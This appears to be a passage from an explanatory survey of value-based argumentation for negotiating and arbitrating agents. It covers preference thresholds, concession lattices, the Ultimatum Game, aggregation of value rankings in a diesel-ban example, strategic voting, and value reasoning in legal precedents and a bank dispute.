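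That comparison shows that checking deals against beliefs is worthwhile, but not how much exchanging reasons adds. The standard agent had no access to the beliefs the researchers later used to judge its deals. A fairer comparison would use an agent that checks each offer against its own beliefs but gives no reasons for refusing. The difference in results between that agent and the full protocol would measure the effect of exchanging reasons.

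Giving reasons also has drawbacks that these percentages don't measure. An agent has to maintain a model of both the other side's preferences and its arguments. A resident who explains about the hospital shifts reveals how badly they need the early finish, and the builder may ask for more in return. An agent that adds the other side's arguments to its own needs protection against false ones, because its existing beliefs may give it no way to attack them. Reasons are more useful between neighbours who will have to live with the result than in a sale between strangers, where offers alone may well be better.

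### Scores and thresholds

An agent that checks offers against a party's values needs a record of those values that it can apply to single proposals. In a VAF, values determine which attacks succeed once all the arguments have been presented. The computer scientists Adam Wyner and Tomasz Zurek apply values earlier, when a party decides what it is willing to argue for. *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict* (Zurek and Wyner, 2022) starts from the observation that people with the same information build their cases from different parts of it.

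Their value-based reasoning framework gives each agent α two functions. ValProp(α, v, p) is a score for how far proposition p promotes value v in that agent's opinion. ValLimit(α, v) is a threshold, the lowest score on v that the agent will tolerate, and a high threshold means that the value is important to the agent. A proposition passes the agent's filter if it does not fall below the threshold on any value:

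for every value v, not (ValProp(α, v, p) < ValLimit(α, v)).

Zurek and Wyner illustrate the thresholds with coffee. The more a person cares about taste, the higher their threshold, so someone who cares a great deal refuses bad coffee that someone who cares little would drink. The filter doesn't average scores across values, so an excellent score on one value cannot make up for a failure on another.

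A question mark can replace a score or a threshold when the agent is indifferent, and the proposition then passes on that value. If the software also stores missing answers as question marks, the builder will appear to have no objection to a plan's effect on sleep even if nobody has asked about it. The published example, which developers may use to test their code, contains an error. Its second agent has a threshold of 2 on one value and gives the third proposition a score of 1, so the proposition should fail, but it passes in the printed result.

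In *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, Wallner, Wyner and Zurek connect the filter to a standard system for building arguments from premises and rules. If a premise fails an agent's filter, the agent discards the premise and any challengeable rule that uses it, and adds the premise's negation. A builder whose filter rejects "drilling stops at eight" will therefore argue against that proposal, not just decline to argue for it.

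This is a realistic model of how people argue, but it is dangerous when applied to facts. If "the site is three weeks behind schedule" fails the resident's filter, the resident's agent will assert that the site is not behind schedule. A VAF prevents such wishful thinking by making every audience rank facts first. Entering established facts as axioms similarly protects them here, because no agent's values can remove an axiom. Wallner and colleagues show why agents must not be able to filter the axioms. Their system allows no attack on an axiom, so if filtering left two agents with contradictory axioms, nothing could resolve the contradiction.

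The scores and thresholds are private, unlike the rankings in a VAF, which the parties use openly to justify their preferences. A mediator also cannot work them out from what a party accepts. *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics* (2024), which applies the same filter to actions, notes that two agents can accept the same propositions with different thresholds and scores. *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* uses the same scores and thresholds for an agent that has to imagine the affected people bargaining instead of having them actually bargain.

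### Giving up less important values

The filter is too strict for most negotiations. The resident and the builder might score the four plans from 0 to 4 as follows, with each party's threshold in brackets. The resident takes "convenience" to mean parking, while the builder takes it to mean freedom to plan shifts.

| Plan | Resident: sleep (3) | Resident: convenience (2) | Resident: livelihood (1) | Builder: livelihood (3) | Builder: convenience (2) | Builder: sleep (1) |
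|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: eight, main road | 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| B: eight, lane | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| C: ten, main road | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| D: ten, lane | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Only plan A passes the resident's filter, and only C and D pass the builder's. If both insist on every threshold, they cannot agree.

In *Satisfaction in Negotiation by Structured Values and Propositions* (2025), Wyner and Zurek let agents trade away propositions tied to less important values to keep those tied to more important ones. Each agent aims for the attainable result that best satisfies its own values, and the agents can agree on the propositions while still disagreeing about the values.

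To represent this, they arrange sets of values in a lattice, which orders sets by which contains which, and match sets of values with sets of propositions. The resident's three values form eight sets, from all three values down to none. A deal that satisfies sleep and convenience is better for the resident than one that satisfies sleep alone. But a deal that satisfies only sleep and one that satisfies only convenience and livelihood cannot be ranked by containment, so the choice between them depends on the resident's own priorities.

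In the example, each party can give up its values one at a time, starting with the least important:

1. The resident stops insisting on livelihood, and the builder on sleep. Nothing changes, because no plan had failed on those values.
2. The resident stops insisting on convenience. Plan B becomes acceptable, so the resident now accepts A and B.
3. The builder stops insisting on convenience. Plan B becomes acceptable here too, so the builder now accepts B, C and D.

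Plan B is the only plan on both lists. The resident loses some parking but keeps the quiet evenings, while the builder loses the freedom to plan late shifts but can still meet the deadline. The agreement needed both concessions. The resident still ranks sleep first, and the builder still ranks livelihood first.

This is the same deal that MiCRO found, but the agent can now explain to the resident which value they compromised on and what they kept in return. It can also detect that the first step was unnecessary. Plan B scores 2 on livelihood for the resident and 4 on sleep for the builder, so both can keep those thresholds. Each needs to lower the convenience threshold only from 2 to 1. If the agent instead recorded that "the resident has given up convenience", it might later accept a plan with no parking at all.

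Each party should also name the values it will not give up, because parties that can give up every value will eventually accept anything. These values serve as a reservation value. A party may exaggerate and claim that it will not give up convenience. If the resident does so here, the only plan left is A, which the builder can accept only by giving up livelihood, so the bluff probably loses the resident a good agreement. Where several plans are acceptable to both sides, the same bluff could help the party that makes it.

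### When the parties' reasons conflict

An agreement can be weaker than it looks when the parties reach it for different reasons. Wallner and colleagues count an argument as collectively accepted when every agent accepts it under the cautious, grounded rule. They prove that the set of these arguments never contains a conflict but may fail to defend its members against attack.

The original example uses letters, but suppose two neighbours both want to keep a park open at night. Someone objects that the park is dangerous after dark. One neighbour answers that cameras will make it safe and the other that volunteer patrols will, but each refuses on principle to rely on the other's solution. They agree only that the park should stay open. Their common position doesn't answer the objection, because each answer depends on something that one neighbour rejects.

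If a mediator announces an agreement at this point, it will break down when somebody has to order the cameras. So before closing a negotiation, the agent should compare the arguments each side used to defend the deal. If the shopkeeper and the cyclist support a lower speed limit for different but compatible reasons, the agreement is sound. If one side's defence depends on a measure the other has ruled out, they still have to negotiate that measure.

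### Why people refuse low offers

In the Ultimatum Game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and if the responder refuses, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible.

People do not play the ultimatum game this way. According to *More Than Opinions* (2025), responders in Western, industrialised societies typically refuse offers of 10 to 30 per cent, and proposers often offer 40 to 50 per cent. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues ran the game in 15 small-scale societies and found a much wider range. Quichua proposers made low offers, while Lamalera proposers often gave away more than half.

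A value-based model can explain the refusals with two values, money and equality. Suppose the proposer offers 2 out of 10. Accepting promotes the responder's money but demotes equality, since the proposer keeps 8. Refusing gains no money but leaves the players equal. A responder who ranks equality above money has a good reason to refuse.

A ranking alone makes the modelled responders too extreme. A responder who ranks equality first would refuse even 4 out of 10, because the split is unequal, while one who ranks money first would accept 1. Real responders mostly fall in between, so the model needs a threshold, such as a rule that only offers below 3 demote equality.

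The proposer also has to guess what the responder will do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Taking Account of the Actions of Others in Value-based Reasoning*, avoid having to assume anything about the other player's beliefs and preferences. Their agent uses only its own, including how likely it thinks each response is. Their related paper, *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, shows how to turn such expected-utility calculations into arguments and objections. "Offer 1, because you keep 9" meets the objection "but the other player will probably refuse". With some invented expectations, the calculation looks like this:

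| Offer out of 10 | Chance of acceptance | Proposer's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.8 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.2 |
| 3 | 70% | 4.9 |
| 4 | 90% | 5.4 |
| 5 | 100% | 5.0 |

Even a proposer who cares only about money should offer 4, so a generous-looking offer is poor evidence of generosity. An agent that infers a party's values from its offers can easily get them wrong.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon report that their model can reproduce the results of the ethnographic experiments. This is encouraging, but it is fairly weak evidence that people hold the values in the model, because such a model can reproduce almost any offer. Changing one number can make a moderate society grasping or lavish. If the proposer in the table expects people to accept 2 nine times out of ten, and 3 every time, the best offer becomes 2, with an average gain of 7.2. If the table's expectations are unchanged but being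 seen as generous is worth 2 units of money to the proposer, and this takes an offer above half, the best offer becomes 6. If a modeller chooses a value profile for each of the 15 societies after seeing its offers, a close match shows only that a suitable profile exists.

A better test would take the profiles from another source, such as a different game or the way people share food and work, and then use them to predict the offers. The field experiments suggest this might work, because play often reflected patterns of everyday life. Comparing rival models is also a stricter test than fitting one. In simulations that compared models, agents with both values and norms stayed within the 95 per cent confidence interval for human play more often than the other agents tested.

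A negotiating agent needs to account for why a party refuses an offer. A resident offered a token payment for months of lost sleep may refuse it even though refusing leaves them with nothing. If the agent accounts only for money, it will treat the refusal as an error or a bluff and repeat the offer. If it has a record that the payment falls below the resident's threshold for fair treatment, it can look for a different kind of offer.

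### How much work joins values, arguments and bargaining

Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems*, argue that researchers have largely neglected negotiation over ethical values, and observe that existing negotiating agents mostly bargain over prices and resources. They discuss software that adjusts its own behaviour while it runs, using the example of an environmental monitoring drone that has to balance the quality of its data against its battery, the wildlife it disturbs and the privacy of people below. Aviation law sets limits that the drone may not cross, but several choices within those limits are defensible. Autili and colleagues want such systems to negotiate those choices with the people affected.

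Most work on negotiation has concentrated on exchanging offers, as Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues also observe, but some frameworks do include ethical values. Wyner and Zurek's account of satisfaction is one. The protocol in *Argument-based Multi-Issue Negotiation*, which has been implemented in working software, allows a deal to be rejected on ethical or legal principles. In *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh simulate agents that consider their own and others' values when they give reasons for their actions and judge the reasons of others, although explaining an action is not the same as bargaining over it.

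One agent negotiates the rules of a shared system, such as who may see a patient's records. It represents what the parties want as values, including patient safety, privacy and national security, and proposes rule changes that promote its own values. In an experiment with human participants, it reached better agreements than a baseline strategy, and did so faster. In some settings the participants also found its negotiations more collaborative and transparent.

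Autili and colleagues' narrower claim, about negotiation among several parties whose values are uncertain and change while the system runs, is better supported. Leaving aside language models trained to negotiate, none of these systems handles all of those conditions. The protocol that combines offers with reasons handles two agents whose utilities stay fixed, and the thresholds in Wyner and Zurek's original framework are also fixed. MiCRO handles three or more parties but does not include values or reasons. If a drone disturbs nobody in winter but disturbs a nesting colony in spring, everyone concerned would have to provide new scores each season, and somebody would have to decide when the old agreement no longer applies.

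## Combining several rankings into one group decision

Some decisions cannot wait for the parties to agree. A city council must either ban diesel cars or allow them, even if its advisers have stopped persuading one another. An agent that has to produce one answer from several rankings can combine the parties' views at different points in the computation:

- It can merge the rankings into one group ranking, then compute which arguments that ranking accepts.
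- It can merge the parties' defeat graphs. A party's defeat graph is what remains of the framework after the agent deletes the attacks that fail under that party's ranking.
- It can compute what each party accepts and merge the conclusions.

### Three experts and a diesel ban

Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, compare the first two routes, using a debate about diesel cars in cities:

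- A (environment): The city should ban diesel cars.
- B (fairness): Artisans deserve protection and cannot afford new vehicles. B attacks A.
- C (fairness): The city can subsidise electric cars for artisans. C attacks B.
- D (infrastructure): Electric cars would need too many new charging stations. D attacks A.
- E (infrastructure): The city can build some charging stations. E attacks D.
- F (economy): The city cannot afford any additional costs. F attacks C, E and G.
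- G (environment): Health matters more than the economy, so the city should spend whatever it needs to. G attacks F.

To merge the rankings of three experts, Lisowski and colleagues use the Borda rule, which gives a value one point for every value that an expert ranks below it. Economy scores 7, fairness 5, environment 4 and infrastructure 2. Applying the procedure for a single ranking to each expert and to the panel gives these results:

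| | Ranking | Accepted | Ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | economy, infrastructure, fairness, environment | B, D, F | no |
| Expert 2 | economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure | A, B, D, F | yes |
| Expert 3 | fairness, environment, economy, infrastructure | A, C, E, G | yes |
| Panel | economy, fairness, environment, infrastructure | B, D, F | no |

The panel rejects the ban, although two of its three members, Experts 2 and 3, would accept it. Expert 2 thinks the city cannot afford the subsidy, but ranks the environment above the artisans' objection. Expert 3 takes the objection seriously, but thinks the subsidy answers it. The merged ranking places economy above fairness, as Experts 1 and 2 do, and fairness above environment, as Experts 1 and 3 do. Together, these preferences leave the artisans' objection unanswered and strong enough to defeat the ban, but only Expert 1 holds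 both.

A majority vote on each attack produces the same defeat graph as the Borda rule, so the problem is not specific to that rule. Voting on the conclusions gives a different answer. Two experts accept each of A, B, D and F, so the panel adopts Expert 2's position and bans diesel cars.

Merging conclusions can produce an incoherent position, however. Suppose three other experts judge the same arguments:

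| | Ranking | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Expert 4 | fairness, economy, infrastructure, environment | C, D, F |
| Expert 5 | infrastructure, economy, fairness, environment | B, E, F |
| Expert 6 | fairness, infrastructure, economy, environment | A, C, E, F |

A majority accepts C, E and F and rejects everything else. The panel therefore rejects both the ban and the two objections to it, a combination that no ranking of the values would produce. *Judgment Aggregation in Multi-Agent Argumentation* (2014) studies ways of merging conclusions that always give a coherent result. With these methods, however, the group's verdict on an argument no longer depends only on the members' verdicts on that argument.

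Whether a group should vote directly on a decision or first agree on a shared ranking depends on what it needs. A council that only has to settle the ban can vote on it. A council that has to publish reasons and apply them to the next case needs a shared ranking, and should check whether that ranking leads to a decision that most members reject.

### Merged graphs that no ranking explains

Experts may be willing to say which attacks they think succeed even if they don't reveal their rankings. The agent can then merge their defeat graphs, for example with a quota rule, which keeps an attack if at least a fixed share of the experts include it. Majority voting is the best-known quota rule.

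With the original panel, majority voting gives a graph that fits the Borda ranking. But suppose Expert 2 puts environment above economy and changes nothing else. Different majorities now rank environment above economy, economy above fairness, and fairness above environment. The merged graph reflects all three preferences. It leads to the ban, but no complete ranking of the values could have produced it, so the council could not say which priorities it had followed.

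Lisowski and colleagues prove that every quota rule can fail in this way. In their proof, arguments with different values attack one another in a ring, and there are as many parties as arguments. Each party thinks that a different attack succeeds and that all the others fail. With enough parties, no attack reaches the quota, so the merged graph contains no attacks. No ranking of the values can produce that graph, because each argument's value would have to rank above its attacker's all the way round the ring, and so above itself.

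The result covers more than quota rules. Any rule for merging graphs is equivalent to a quota rule if it has these properties:

- It is anonymous, so it ignores who submitted which graph.
- It is monotonic, so extra support never removes an attack.
- It is independent, so whether it keeps an attack depends only on which parties included that attack.

A designer who wants every merged graph to have a ranking behind it therefore has to give up at least one of them.

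Giving up anonymity or monotonicity does not help much, because of a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. Suppose a rule merges rankings of three or more options, respects every preference that all voters share, and orders each pair of options only by how the voters order that pair. Arrow proved that such a rule must always copy the same voter's ranking. Lisowski and colleagues apply this result to defeat graphs using a framework of three arguments, each with its own value and each attacking the other two. In each pair, only the attack from the argument with the higher-ranked value succeeds, so a party's defeat graph contains the same information as its ranking. A rule that merged these graphs fairly would therefore also merge rankings fairly, which Arrow's theorem rules out.

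One way to guarantee a justifiable graph is to choose the most representative of the submitted graphs. On the original panel, the graphs of Experts 1 and 2 each differ from the majority graph by one attack, while Expert 3's differs by three. The rule therefore produces a tie between Experts 1 and 2, who disagree about the ban.

### Preferences that do not show in a graph

Merging rankings always gives the group a ranking it can cite. Pu, Luo and colleagues (2013) proposed merging preferences for these frameworks in *Social Welfare Semantics for Value-Based Argumentation Framework*, and Lisowski and colleagues later compared this approach with merging graphs. However, even when the parties see the dispute in exactly the same way, merging their rankings can produce a different group decision.

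In the diesel debate, no fairness argument attacks an infrastructure argument, or the reverse. If Expert 2 swaps those two values, which are adjacent at the bottom of the ranking, the same attacks succeed and Expert 2 accepts the same arguments. But the swap lowers fairness to 4 points, level with environment. If the panel breaks the tie in favour of environment, as Lisowski and colleagues do in their example, B no longer defeats A, and the panel accepts the ban even though Expert 2's own view of the debate hasn't changed.

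Lisowski and colleagues prove that with three or more values, every rule for merging rankings has this weakness if it respects unanimous preferences and does not simply copy one party's ranking. The weakness disappears in frameworks with only two values, and in those where every pair of values conflicts directly, meaning that an argument with one value attacks an argument with the other. Each party's graph then shows everything about its ranking that could matter. In the diesel debate, only five of the six pairs of values conflict directly, so it does not meet the second condition.

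Having only two values removes the problem with merging graphs, because there are then at most two possible defeat graphs and a majority among an odd number of parties chooses one. This is another reason to keep the list of values short, provided that the analyst doesn't merge values that the parties regard as different. Direct conflict between every pair doesn't remove the problem, because the framework in the proof based on Arrow's theorem already includes such conflict.

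For other disputes, Lisowski and colleagues propose a compromise:

1. Each party submits its defeat graph.
2. A selection rule, fixed in advance, picks one ranking that explains each graph.
3. A rule such as Borda merges the selected rankings.
4. The agent uses the merged ranking to compute the group's defeat graph.

The result is always based on a ranking, and the same graphs give the same result as long as the arguments keep the same values. The procedure also inherits anonymity and respect for unanimous views from the Borda rule. But the hidden choice is just as arbitrary as before, even though it is now made consistently. Whoever wrote the selection rule may have decided the diesel ban by choosing how to rank two values whose order Expert 2's graph leaves open.

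An agent can avoid this by trying every ranking that fits each expert's graph. Two rankings fit Expert 1's graph, two fit Expert 2's, and one fits Expert 3's. Three of the four combinations lead the panel to reject the ban, and the fourth produces the tie. The agent can ask Expert 2 whether fairness or infrastructure matters more. If Expert 2 says fairness, the panel rejects the ban. If the answer is infrastructure, the agent has to ask Expert 1 the same question, and the tie arises only if Expert 1 also says infrastructure.

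### Checking whether rankings explain the disagreement

All of this assumes that the parties' graphs differ because their rankings differ. *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* (Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues, 2017), the source of the diesel example, shows how to test that assumption. A set of graphs is *rationalisable* if a common set of attacks, a common assignment of values and one ranking for each party could have produced it.

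If nobody has supplied the common attacks, the agent can use every attack that at least one party reports. When each argument may have its own value and rankings may be incomplete, a party's graph passes if it meets these conditions:

- It contains no attack from outside the common set.
- The attacks that it omits do not form a cycle.
- It does not keep an attack by X on Y if a chain of omitted attacks leads from X to Y. To omit the chain, the party must rank Y's value above X's, and then X's attack on Y would fail too.

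If each argument's value is already fixed, the agent applies the same tests but treats arguments with the same value as linked. It can test each party separately, and the tests run quickly even for large disputes.

Suppose one party reports that A defeats B, a second that B defeats A, and a third that neither defeats the other. No ranking explains the third report, because the third party would have to rank A's value above B's and B's above A's. Airiau and colleagues suggest that an online debating system could catch this during the debate and ask the third party whether it really sees no conflict between A and B. When rankings can't explain the reports, the parties may be interpreting an argument differently or disagreeing about which value it serves. Merging their graphs would hide this disagreement, so an agent should check for it before merging the graphs.

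Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because incomplete rankings can fit many graphs. When Expert 2 puts environment first, the panel's merged graph passes even though no complete ranking fits it. The graph does fit a ranking that puts environment above economy and infrastructure but doesn't compare fairness with any other value. Attacks between unranked values succeed, so fairness arguments can still defeat environmental ones under this ranking.

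The problem becomes harder if the analyst limits how many values can be used to explain the graphs. Airiau and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for any limit of three or more values when parties may know different arguments. Their proof uses the known hard problem of colouring the points of a graph with a limited number of colours so that no two linked points share one. They treat points as arguments, links as conflicts and colours as values. For each pair of conflicting arguments, they add a party that knows only those two and reports no defeat between them, so the two arguments need different values. Finding a small enough set of values is then as hard as colouring the graph.

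If the graphs pass, Airiau and colleagues suggest inferring the parties' rankings and merging them with the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that disagrees with theirs on the fewest pairs in total. On the original diesel panel, this rule gives the same ranking as Borda.

### How much weight a minority gets

In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) present a method that lets the designer choose how much influence minorities have on the group ranking. Each value gets the group position R that minimises the sum, over all parties, of |Rᵢ − R|ᵖ, where Rᵢ is the value's position in party i's ranking and the designer chooses p. With p = 1, R is the median position, which favours the majority. With p = 2, it is the mean. As p grows, the most distant parties count for more, and at p = ∞ the method minimises the largest distance between any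 party and the group.

Applied to the three original experts, this setting changes the decision:

| p | Group ranking | Ban? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure | yes |
| 2 | economy, fairness, environment, infrastructure | no |
| ∞ | economy and fairness tied, above environment and infrastructure tied | no |

Lera-Leri and colleagues applied the method to the energy policy views of 795 residents of a Dutch municipality. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness tied with nature and landscape at the top, above leadership, cooperation and self-determination. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness alone came first. At p = ∞, all five values tied. If some people rank each value first and others rank it last, only the middle position minimizes the largest distance.

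A complete tie between values doesn't help an agent settle a dispute, because the VAF then works like Dung's framework without values. In the diesel debate, extreme concern for the worst-off party produces such a tie. F and G then defeat each other, and the permissive rule allows either {A, C, E, G} or {B, D, F}, which is the dilemma the group started with.

The group ranking can also depend on the weights. In data from 34 European countries, Lera-Leri and colleagues found that religiosity ranked above permissiveness at every value of p they reported when all countries had equal weight. When they weighted countries by population, permissiveness ranked higher at p = 1 and p = 2, but religiosity ranked higher at p = 3. The weights have no effect at p = ∞.

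There are good reasons to depart from a simple majority. Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding Our Moral Values*, give the example of replacing stairs with ramps, which matters greatly to the few voters who need it. They also note that only about 6.5 per cent of Paris residents voted in the city's 2023 participatory budget, and that low turnout tends to favour wealthier people. A moderately higher p could partly correct for this, but it amplifies any unusual ranking, whether from a neglected group or a lone extremist. A designer who knows which group is missing would do better to find out what that group thinks.

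Abia Alonso and colleagues also propose choosing the group ranking by its consequences. Under their principle of "Minimal Decision Divergence", the group uses the ranking whose decisions are closest to those the individual rankings would give. If an agent counts differences in accepted arguments, the Borda ranking differs from the three original experts' positions in 8 places, while Expert 2's ranking differs in 7. The agent would therefore choose Expert 2's ranking and the ban, and the council would get a coherent set of reasons for what most of its experts wanted. The principle seems the best default for a small panel, though the agent should give the proposed action extra weight if people mainly care about the action.

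A group may not need a single ranking. In *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements*, Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues (2026) let people form several groups, each with its own agreement. Each person's agent starts with that person's values and a limit on how far it will concede. It repeatedly moves towards the agents it is linked to, while its starting position pulls it back, and it drops any link that exceeds either agent's limit. When they used data on 876 participants in the Dutch energy consultation, the strictest limits produced 45 groups, many with one member, and looser limits produced 8, 3 and then 1. With eight groups, the proposal to make the municipality a sustainable energy provider for the whole country came first in one group and last in another.

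Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues report much higher individual utilities with separate agreements than with a single one. This is partly a result of how they define utility, as the closeness of an agreement to a person's original values, so smaller groups of similar people are bound to score well. They also derived the limits from the distances between participants, without asking anyone how far they would concede. Separate agreements can work where policies can differ between districts, but not for deciding whether to allow diesel cars in one city centre.

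For online discussions, *Combining Voting and Abstract Argumentation to Understand Online Discussions* (2024) instead considers how well a consistent set of comments represents the voters. This addresses a weakness of voting on one argument at a time, which can leave a minority unrepresented even when its views are compatible with the majority's.

### Strategic voting over values

A party that knows how the agent will merge the rankings can gain by submitting a false ranking, just as it can gain by misreporting its preferences in a dialogue. Expert 3 wants the diesel ban but sees that the panel is about to reject it. If Expert 3 claims to rank environment above fairness, environment rises to 5 points and fairness falls to 4, so the artisans' objection fails and the ban goes through. Expert 2 can get the same result by moving environment to the top of its ranking and fairness to the bottom.

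Expert 2's other option is to swap fairness and infrastructure. This produces a tie at worst, and it secures the ban if ties favour environment. It is also harder to detect, because the swap doesn't change which arguments Expert 2 accepts, so comparing the ranking with what Expert 2 has said about the debate wouldn't expose it.

Changing the voting rule does not, in general, remove the incentive to lie. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that any rule for choosing one winner, if it can produce three or more different winners, either gives one voter all the power or sometimes rewards a false ballot. A majority vote between two options does neither, so when the only question is whether to ban diesel cars, a direct vote gives the experts no reason to lie. If the group needs a ranking, the agent can collect rankings before the parties know which dispute they will apply to,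 so that nobody can tell which lie would help them.

### Shared arguments and shared meanings

Lisowski and colleagues assume that all parties know the same arguments and agree on which value each one promotes, which they acknowledge is restrictive. If Expert 3 did not know about the subsidy for artisans, Expert 3 would have no answer to the artisans' objection and would reject the ban. The vote on the conclusion would then be two to one against the ban, although nobody's values had changed. An agent should therefore share every argument with all parties before it collects rankings or votes.

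A party may also leave out an argument on purpose. Airiau and colleagues mention people who refuse to use arguments that appeal to a value they regard as taboo. The tests Airiau and colleagues propose can handle parties with different sets of arguments, but the agent must decide whether a party doesn't know a missing argument or refuses to use it, because only ignorance calls for more information.

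Parties who share a value may also understand it differently, as Mary and Jane did with happiness. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which infers priorities from people's choices, assumes that everyone understands the values in a similar way. Abia Alonso and colleagues give a case where this assumption fails, in which some people associate security with gun control and others with owning a gun. Averaging their views of what promotes security could produce a definition that nobody holds. The researchers suggest splitting the value into public security and personal security, which leaves the two sides with an ordinary disagreement about how to rank the two values.

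Priorities can also depend on circumstances. *Accounting for Context* (2026) proves that a broad class of methods for aggregating moral preferences can violate the weak Pareto principle, which requires the group to prefer one option to another whenever every member does. The result is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every subgroup reverses in the pooled data. Suppose every expert rates health 9 and cost 8 during a smog alert, and health 3 and cost 2 on an ordinary day. If researchers ask about health mostly on ordinary days and about cost mostly during alerts, cost will average higher, even though every expert puts health first in both situations. An agent that learns rankings from past decisions should compare values only within the same circumstances.

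## Decisions by a third-party agent that answers to several stakeholders

An arbitrating agent decides a dispute for the parties instead of helping them agree. It still needs a ranking of values, and voting over the parties' own rankings often won't produce one, because two parties with opposite rankings tie. If the agent breaks the tie with a ranking its designer happened to choose, the losing party can fairly ask why that ranking should bind anyone. The agent could instead apply the priorities of courts and legislatures, follow norms the stakeholders wrote down in advance, or compare how strongly each affected person could object.

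### Clear law or useful activity

Judges face this problem when rules and precedents leave a case open. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's view that judges must then weigh the competing interests in the particular case. Researchers in AI and law met the same problem when their programs could argue both sides from earlier cases but had no grounds for choosing between them. Atkinson and Bench-Capon credit Donald Berman and Carole Hafner with proposing, in 1993, that such cases be decided for the side whose victory better serves the purposes of the law.

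Berman and Hafner took their examples from disputes over wild animals. In *Pierson v Post*, a New York case of 1805, Post was hunting a fox with hounds when Pierson intercepted it, killed it with a fence rail and carried it off. Atkinson and Bench-Capon's framework covers seven such cases. The part that matters most for the fox has five arguments:

- A: Post had a right to the fox. This is the claim itself, so it has no value attached, and any attack on it succeeds.
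- B (clear law): Post never possessed the fox. B attacks A.
- E (clear law): Post was making an effort that promised to succeed. E attacks B.
- M (clear law): Mere pursuit does not give possession. M attacks E and O.
- O (useful activity): A reasonable prospect of capture is enough. Hunting vermin is useful, and the law should encourage it. O attacks M.

M comes from the majority opinion and O from the dissent. The relative ranking of clear law and useful activity breaks the tie between them.

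| | Clear law first | Useful activity first |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that fails | O on M | M on O |
| Accepted | B, M | A, E, O |
| Owner of the fox | Pierson | Post |

The majority put clear law first, so Pierson kept the fox. A rule that requires capture is easy to apply, whereas hunters could easily dispute how likely someone was to catch an animal.

An agent deciding a similar dispute could infer from this result that clear law ranks above useful activity. Bench-Capon and Giovanni Sartor developed such inferences into a theory of legal reasoning, in which a program derives preferences from precedents and applies them to new cases. But it isn't always clear which value decided a precedent. In *Keeble v Hickergill* (1707), Keeble lured ducks to a rented pond and shot them for sale, until Hickergill maliciously scared them away with gunfire. The court found for Keeble. Some scholars think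 it was protecting a valuable trade, while others think it was protecting a man on his own land, and an agent would learn a different preference from each reading.

The same value can also help one claimant and harm another, as judicial restraint did in two disputes over a catch. In *Young v Hitchens* (1844), a fisherman had almost closed his net when a rival slipped through the gap and took the fish. The English court found for the rival, partly because it thought judges should not regulate competition. In *Ghen v Rich* (1881), a Massachusetts court awarded a whale to the man who had harpooned it, although somebody else had found it washed ashore and sold it. The award followed an established whaling convention, which the court thought judges should not overturn. An agent therefore has to rebuild the arguments in each new case, and cannot just favour the type of claimant that the value helped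 last time.

A later court may also rank the values differently. If it cared more about economic activity than about limiting its own role, it could disregard the objection to regulating competition. The fisherman's complaint of unfair competition would then succeed, and so would his claim to the fish. Atkinson and Bench-Capon think such a change quite possible, since attitudes to regulating competition swing back and forth. They quote Justice Thurgood Marshall, who wrote in a 1972 death-penalty case that respect for precedent "would bow to changing values".

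An agent should therefore store each preference with the court, date and issue it came from. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives a formal test for which decisions are still binding. A decision can bind only those courts that are under the authority of the court that made it. It loses its force if a court with the power to overrule it does so, or if the judges who made it ignored a precedent that bound them. Without these checks, an agent in Massachusetts might apply a preference from an 1844 English case to a dispute between two fishing companies today.

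### A customer sues a bank

*Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (Prajescu and Confalonieri, 2025) uses a court's priorities to decide a modern dispute. A customer, Chris, reports an unauthorised payment. The bank refunds it, then concludes that the payment was properly authenticated and demands the money back. Chris sues, saying somebody hacked the account.

| Argument | Value | Attacks |
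|---|---|---|
| C1: Chris deserves a full refund. | customer protection | B1 |
| C2: The bank failed to protect the account. | customer protection | B1 |
| C3: The bank's security was too weak. | system security | B1 |
| C4: The bank should have noticed that the payment was suspicious. | system security | B3 |
| C5: Somebody hacked the account. | customer protection | B4 |
| B1: The bank is not liable. | fairness | C1 |
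| B2: The bank warned Chris about phishing several times. | compliance with the law | C2 |
| B3: The payment was correctly authenticated. | fairness | C1 |
| B4: Chris shared the login details negligently. | due diligence | C1, C5 |

Prajescu and Confalonieri suppose that the court ranks customer protection first, then compliance with the law, fairness, system security and due diligence. Every attack on C1 then fails, and Chris wins. They list only C1, C2 and C5 as the winning set and say that B1 and B3 defeat C3 and C4, but their list of attacks doesn't include these. With the attacks as listed, only B1 and B4 are defeated. The other seven arguments survive, including the bank's claims that it warned Chris and authenticated the payment correctly.

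The result depends heavily on the assumed ranking, since Chris wins under only 45 of the 120 ways to rank the five values. For Chris to win, customer protection has to rank above due diligence, and fairness must not rank above both customer protection and system security. Prajescu and Confalonieri acknowledge that courts differ and change their priorities. They base their ranking on what courts typically prioritise, not on particular decisions.

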